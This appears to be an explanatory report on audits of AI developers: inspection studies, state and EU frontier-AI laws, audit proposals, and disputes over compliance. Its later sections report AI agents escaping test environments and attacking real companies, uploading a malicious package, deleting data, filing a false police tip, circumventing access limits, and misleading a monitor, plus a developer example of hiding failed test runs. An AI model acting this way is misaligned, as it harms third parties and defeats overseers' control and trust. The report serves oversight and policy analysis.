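Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%).

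The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that firms keep. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, as Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress under the same title, so a workplace could look more dangerous after an inspection just because it recorded more of its injuries. Levine also testified that the decline in injuries seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

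Critics of safety regulation argue that it destroys jobs, so the researchers also tested for business losses:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The firms had 34 employees on average, so the lower end of the interval for employment is a loss of about a sixth of one job per firm, which makes a large average job loss unlikely. The test for sales was much less precise and doesn't rule out a fall of 8%. Slightly fewer of the inspected firms went out of business (4.4% against 5.6%), but the difference was not significant.

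Levine described the study as a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence, but the US Department of Labor, in a review for a research database, classed it as nonexperimental and rated its evidence "moderate". Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew them from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The Department's description is more accurate, though the two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

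### A larger test with a real lottery

The same researchers later studied a programme in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. This time they knew which workplaces had lost the draw. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the study covered 13,251 establishments between 2001 and 2010. Over the year of the draw and the next three, the workplaces OSHA drew had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those it did not draw. If inspections had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The study found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

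The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a much larger effect, a 9% fall over five years for each inspection. Part of the difference is that the 3% is an average over all the workplaces OSHA drew for inspection, and it inspected only about 80% of them. It also inspected 24% of the workplaces it didn't draw within the next three years. Being drawn therefore raised the chance of an inspection by about 56 percentage points, so the 3% fall implies a fall of roughly 5% per inspection (3% ÷ 0.56). The rest of the difference must come from the longer period or from other choices in the analysis. The 3% figure deserves more weight because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance.

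Even a modest effect could justify the cost of an inspection. Arnold Ventures estimates that each inspection costs OSHA about $3,400 and, conservatively, prevents 0.8 serious injuries. That is around $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting employers' spending on workplace safety improvements.

### Extra inspections and better-aimed ones

More inspections don't always help much. Alongside the auditor experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018).

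This result need not conflict with the California one, because the two studies tested different things. The comparison firms in California had gone at least two years without an inspection when the researchers matched them, while inspectors in Gujarat had visited almost 80% of the plants in the auditor experiment in the year before it began. A first visit can uncover problems that a second one a few months later would only confirm.

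The researchers' explanation is that the random visits were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to pollute the most ten times. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though it had poor information about plants' pollution.

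Johnson and colleagues similarly estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many. These estimates are calculated from past data and could prove too optimistic in practice. But unlike OFCCP's failed risk model, they rest on a lottery for inspections.

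### What India adopted

The Gujarat board approved a version of the new audit rules in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that supported the study. This version included random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers had warned that auditors might eventually collude with the people who checked them.

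India's national government has since adopted part of the design. In its Environment Audit Rules, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment of auditors and lets them enter sites and take samples when a government body assigns the audit. But it leaves fees to later guidelines, and the rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report generally prevails, which Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises as a weakness. We can't tell from the Gujarat experiment how well random assignment will work without the rest of the design.

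### Harms that someone can measure

None of these studies compared a visit with a review of documents. The California and federal studies compared inspection with no inspection. An inspector who visits a factory may order repairs, give advice or make managers pay attention to safety, and the studies can't separate these effects. They also can't measure general deterrence.

The Gujarat design depends on repeatable measurements. A second engineer can sample the same pipe ten days later and should get roughly the same reading. Hiring auditors have no such instrument, because although a second officer could recalculate the selection rates from a contractor's files, if the files were wrong this would only test the first officer's arithmetic. The nearest equivalent to a second sample is to go back to the original applications and the people the firm rejected.

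The safety studies' method also works only for harms that happen often. The California estimate of 9.4% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If injuries had been a hundred times rarer, that margin would have been roughly ten times as wide, and a study of the same size could not have distinguished a halving of injuries from no change. For rare harms, including some that people fear from AI, counting what happens after an audit is therefore a poor way to tell whether it worked.

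## What does an audit of an AI developer consist of in late 2026?

In December 2026, an audit of an AI developer usually means that outside specialists test one of its models, on terms the developer has agreed to. A developer's safety framework is its written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. No US law in force requires an outsider to check whether a developer follows its own framework, though Illinois will require this from 2028. Researchers have proposed deeper audits, in which outsiders would interview staff, read internal records and examine models directly, but the most demanding versions aren't feasible yet.

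### What three states require developers to write

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes three very similar laws on frontier AI, passed by California, New York and Illinois. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most of their duties on developers that had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

All three deal with "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California law, which defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.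 The definition would not cover a model that gave harmful medical advice to thousands of patients.

The California law has applied since 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model) from theft. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

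The law largely lets the developer decide what goes in its framework. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic but doesn't have to meet any minimum standard of testing. Once written, though, the framework is binding. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. A developer that promises more therefore has more ways to break the law, which is a reason to promise little or write vaguely. But because the frameworks are published, anyone can compare them, which gives developers a reason to promise more and be specific.

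Anyone can read the framework, except for passages the developer removes to protect trade secrets or security, but the law doesn't require anyone to check it. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of serious safety incidents, but it doesn't have to review frameworks. If a developer skipped a promised test without disclosing it, the Attorney General would probably have to learn of it from an employee. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report problems internally.

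New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive their reports and can write further rules, such as requiring developers to submit their frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amended version cut the legislature's original maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

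| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Who reads the framework | The public | The public | The public and, from 2028, an auditor |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Financial services department, within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours |
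| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer counts as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The share would be far smaller for the biggest developers, although a state could seek penalties for several violations at once.

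### The audit Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. It is the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year.

According to Latham & Watkins' law firm alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and nothing in the audit clause stops it from hiring a different one the next year if it dislikes the report. Polluting industrial plants in Gujarat could switch auditors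 in the same way.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The access clause doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing models. An auditor may well need interviews, because they have to assess whether the developer has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework, and an organisation chart wouldn't show that. But a developer that refused interviews could argue that the clause requires it to provide only materials.

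In the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers one section, which contains the duties to publish a framework, comply with it, report on new models and make no false statements about any of this. The duty to report safety incidents is in another section, although Latham & Watkins describes the audit as covering the whole law.

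In much of the audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. Suppose a framework promises that outside biologists will test a model before release if it does well on an internal screening. The auditor can find out whether and when the test took place, and who read the results before release. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the test was any good, or whether the screening was strict enough to trigger it.

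In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and explain which information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Readers will therefore learn something about how thorough each audit was, unless that information is redacted. The developer doesn't have to delay or withdraw a model because of a bad report.

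Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first. Accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or enough independence from the developers.

### Europe's rules

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. From August 2026, the Act as adopted allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

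Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which many have signed. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar in safety to one that has already been assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

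Those tests concern the model, but the code also requires someone to assess whether the company's procedures for managing risk are adequate. The company can give this job to its own staff or to an outside firm. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that the code's eighth commitment has each company assign responsibility for the assessment and report the results to its board or an equivalent body.

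### Could federal law replace the state rules?

Congress could override the state laws, and several proposals in 2026 would have done so. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined new transparency duties and independent verification organisations with a three-year restriction on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced part of the draft as a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

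Senate negotiators had a different draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, which is voluntary for developers.

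If Congress passes its own law, developers covered by the Illinois law might still need a similar audit. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law instead of the state one, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

### What outsiders have checked so far

Most of the in-depth outside reviews that developers have commissioned concern what a model can do. Gomez and colleagues list three organisations that carry out these reviews: METR, a research non-profit, tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research tests for scheming and deception, and Irregular tests how well models can attack computer systems. Developers also obtain standard security certificates. But as of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any outside check covered a developer's governance or its compliance with its safety framework.

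Most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When developers grant more access, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. A reader of a favourable report may therefore not know whether the reviewer looked at the model's training, or whether the developer held back a less favourable finding.

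The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider checks the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing whether they measure the right thing, or reviewing the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses different methods, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards as a criminal might. In a third kind, the outsider runs tests that the developer lacks the expertise or staff to run. This is a weaker check on the developer than the other two because the outsider is doing some of the developer's own safety work.

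The Forum acknowledges that reviewers who work only from documents can miss important problems. A document describes how a safeguard should work, which may not be how it works under attack. A reviewer who reads the plan for a test won't notice a mistake made while running it. The Forum recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", as a complement to internal ones, and its report doesn't cover assessments of regulatory compliance. The report is therefore of limited help to whoever designs the first Illinois audits. The Forum also notes that tests of frontier capabilities have no common technical standards, whereas auditors under the Illinois law are expected to follow "generally accepted auditing standards".

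Outside Illinois, American lawmakers have asked for little more. The California and New York laws require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but, as Latham & Watkins points out, don't require an audit. The federal review of new models is voluntary.

### Proposals for checking the whole company

The proposal closest to the Illinois audit came a year before it. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, suggest that an independent party assess whether a developer is following its framework. They break the design of such a review into six questions:

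1. Who conducts the review?
2. What information can the reviewer use?
3. How does the reviewer assess compliance?
4. What does the public learn about the results?
5. How do the findings affect the development and release of models?
6. When does the review take place?

For each question, they suggest a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach. A developer could choose different levels for different questions. For example, it might show the reviewer a great deal but publish almost nothing, which would help its board more than it would help the public. The Illinois law specifies who can do the review, how often, and what gets published, but mostly leaves the fifth question to the developer.

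Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They weigh these benefits against the cost, the risk that secrets will leak and the possible damage to a developer's reputation. Borrowing methods from other industries could reduce these problems, but some risk to reputation is unavoidable because a review that could never embarrass the developer wouldn't reassure many people.

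Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond the framework. In their proposal, auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and also compare its practices with regulations and the best practice in the industry. That would partly solve the problem of a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security and social harms such as addiction. Auditors could see model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power, and could interview staff. How much they saw would depend on the level of assurance, for which the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

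| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
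| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If auditors can rule out significant deception only at AAL-4 (last row), a developer could have misled its auditor and still received a clean report from any audit now available. Such a report can still be useful, because most failures to follow a safety procedure probably come from haste or confusion, which a company may not try to hide.

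To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, the proposal also calls for standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and research into ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits or gain from them. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to want other evidence that the audits would be worth their cost, though it doesn't make the account of current practice wrong.

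Gomez and colleagues propose a cheaper first step, an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Large listed companies and banks already have these teams. An internal team can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but its members may depend on the company for their careers. A developer could reduce that problem by having its chief auditor work with outside specialists.

An audit of an AI developer can examine its models, the systems around them or its governance. Auditors might check whether a model's safety filters block harmful requests, who can copy the model's weights, or whether the safety committee can actually stop a release. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and the results go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance changes more slowly, so an audit of it stays accurate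 for longer.

Timing matters for outside audits too. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, which would mean about three between yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. They would also add reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

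### Three kinds of evidence

These arrangements differ most in what the auditor gets to examine. The table groups them by the evidence they use.

| Evidence | Arrangement | In use in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | Disclosures under the California and New York laws | California only, with no auditor |
| | Reviews of test methods and safety arguments | Yes, voluntary |
| Documents with internal records or interviews | Illinois audits, though the law doesn't mention interviews | From 2028 |
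| | Framework compliance reviews, if the developer gives enough access | Little evidence of any by late 2025 |
| Direct tests of models | Evaluations by METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and others | Yes, mostly voluntary |
| | Outside tests under the EU code | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions |
| All three | The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose | Not in full |
| | Internal audit with full access | Proposed |

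Direct tests and document reviews check different things, so the tests aren't simply a better version of the reviews. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The developer reports that its new model completed 18 and releases it without the safeguards.

An auditor who sees only the framework and the final test report will conclude that the developer followed its rule, even if the developer ran the test three times, with scores of 23, 21 and 18, and reported only the last. The auditor might learn this by reading internal logs and talking to the engineers. Leaving out the first two scores would be a serious breach even if the model turned out to be harmless.

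An outside tester could rerun the 100 tasks, but one rerun would provide little evidence. If the model has an 18% chance of completing each task, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.18 × 0.82), or 3.8 tasks, so it would score 20 or more about a third of the time by chance. Ten reruns would cut the standard deviation of the average score to about 1.2 tasks. The tester could also give the model better tools or more time. If it then completed 40 tasks, the developer's test was too easy to pass and the model should have had the safeguards. But the tester wouldn't find out about the two discarded runs unless the developer also handed over its logs.

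## Do AI developers do what their safety documents say?

Nobody has proved that a frontier AI developer knowingly ignored its own safety framework, but few outsiders have had enough access to find out. Researchers who score the companies rely mostly on what the companies publish. A watchdog and California's attorney general have each accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and OpenAI disputes this. Anthropic has disclosed that its models broke into real computer systems during tests, a fact nobody could have learned from its safety framework.

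### Scores based on public information

Outsiders have rarely checked whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and there are no standardised external audits, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Scoring safety frameworks is easier than checking whether developers follow them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

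These scores measure what companies promise, not what they do. Ranking developers by the share of promises they keep could favour those that promise less. Suppose one developer promises 10 safety measures and carries out 9, while another promises 30 and carries out 20. The first would rank higher, with 90% of its promises kept against 67%, even though the second carries out more than twice as many measures.

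*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring conduct. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, using what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on securing model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights, so the other five averaged about 54%.

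A zero here could mean that a company protected its weights poorly, or that it protected them well but published nothing about it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. The scores are also weak evidence of how well a company runs its tests. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, less than a year before agents running on its experimental models attacked another company.

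### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it (Fortune, 2026).

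OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the rule. According to OpenAI, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report it released with the model.

An outsider can't easily settle this kind of dispute. If OpenAI's staff had always read the rule narrowly, the company followed its framework as it understood it. If they adopted that reading because the safeguards weren't ready, the framework didn't constrain the release. Emails and drafts from before the release could show which happened.

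The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the California law. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier will determine what precautions the company takes. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

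OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the reports published with the models. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private or never did the assessments. Not doing the assessments would be much more serious, because the company would have skipped safety work it promised.

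### The lawsuit over OpenAI's tests

The most serious allegations concern OpenAI's internal testing. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. California's attorney general opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In November, the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and putting the public at risk (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)).

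The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but the state alleges that the company broke its internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped the test environment. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

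No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI disputes them and says it published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

The case also shows how much more an investigator can learn than a reader of public reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says that in September the company had publicly disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour. The two figures may not be comparable, since one report can cover several incidents. But the state says that even with subpoenas it has received mostly public material and redacted messages.

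### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried a similar approach for longer. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice. Penalties start at $500 and rise to about $1,500, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144*.

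*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers that students checked, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer that doesn't use such software needs no audit, and employers had a lot of discretion in deciding whether their software was covered. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell whether an employer that published nothing had followed the law.

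In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how well New York City was enforcing Local Law 144. The city's enforcement agency had found one instance of potential non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances that the agency had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The city found one violation among 32 companies, a rate of about 3%, the same as OFCCP reported for discrimination. If the 17 potential violations were genuine and each involved a different company, more than half of the companies were breaking the law and the city had caught about 6% of the violations. The companies may not have been typical, and potential violations can have innocent explanations. Still, the city's low finding rate was clearly a poor guide to compliance.

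The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had particular trouble with employers that didn't disclose their use of AI or didn't post an audit, so an employer that published a flawed audit was easier to catch than one that published nothing. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

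None of this shows whether the hiring software was biased. The researchers and the Comptroller checked whether employers had met the law's requirements, and an employer could meet all of them while using software that treated applicants unfairly.

### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The same outside partner built all the tests.

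In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

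Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models wrote and did. That search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR's outside investigation of the incidents. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, that Anthropic had overlooked for about seven months. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

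Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said the incidents looked more like operational failures than misbehaviour, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed unless that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote.

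For auditors, a model's written reasoning is another record produced by the system they are checking. Anthropic found that one of its new automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's tests.

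Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it checked recent internal tests and found, besides these four cases, various other configuration mistakes that its models had made use of. None led to a break-in outside the test environment.

An outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a separate case directly. In 9 of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute published its findings on 4 August. It had deliberately given the model internet access, so its test design also made the harm possible.

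### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a second set of problems. Its models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on paid or protected data. They had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

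In one case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page did not describe the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains.

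The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact", and the police records support this for the false tip. For most of the other cases, readers have to rely on the company's account, because it withheld the organisations' names and some details. It said it did this at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

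### What could a reader have noticed?

The two disclosures would have presented different problems to an auditor, depending on what the auditor could see.

| What the auditor sees | Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Milder examples of the same behaviour, but not the break-ins | No sign of the tip before October |
| Instructions to the model | A false statement that it had no internet access, and no list of permitted targets | No ban on submitting forms |
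| Transcripts of the test | Contact with real internet addresses | The submitted form |
| Records held by others | Traces at the companies attacked | The tip in the police's spam records |

Someone who read only Anthropic's framework and its reports on new models could have learned that its models sometimes behaved recklessly, but not that one had broken into a real company. Anthropic's own testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious either.

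An auditor who read the instructions carefully before the test began might have prevented the false tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The instructions would have misled an auditor about the break-ins, because they described the environment as closed. The auditor would have had to test the connection or check what the model had contacted.

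Someone with access to the transcripts can still miss a problem by looking in the wrong place, as Anthropic's first search showed. A random sample would also easily miss a rare problem. If 7 of 141,000 transcripts contained a serious incident, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including any. Searching for a specific warning sign, such as a public internet address, would work much better.

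### When a developer changes the promise

A developer can also close the gap between its document and its conduct by changing the document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main voluntary safety framework, originally committed the company to pause developing more powerful models if it couldn't meet its own safety standards for them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause.

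Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards continued, the world could become less safe. It also said a single company might need government help to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. In its September analysis of the break-ins, Anthropic said it supports a coordinated, verifiable slowdown in frontier development.

In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about, and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

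A promise to pause matters most when a pause would be expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to amend the promise. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good, but anyone who had relied on the old commitment still lost its protection.

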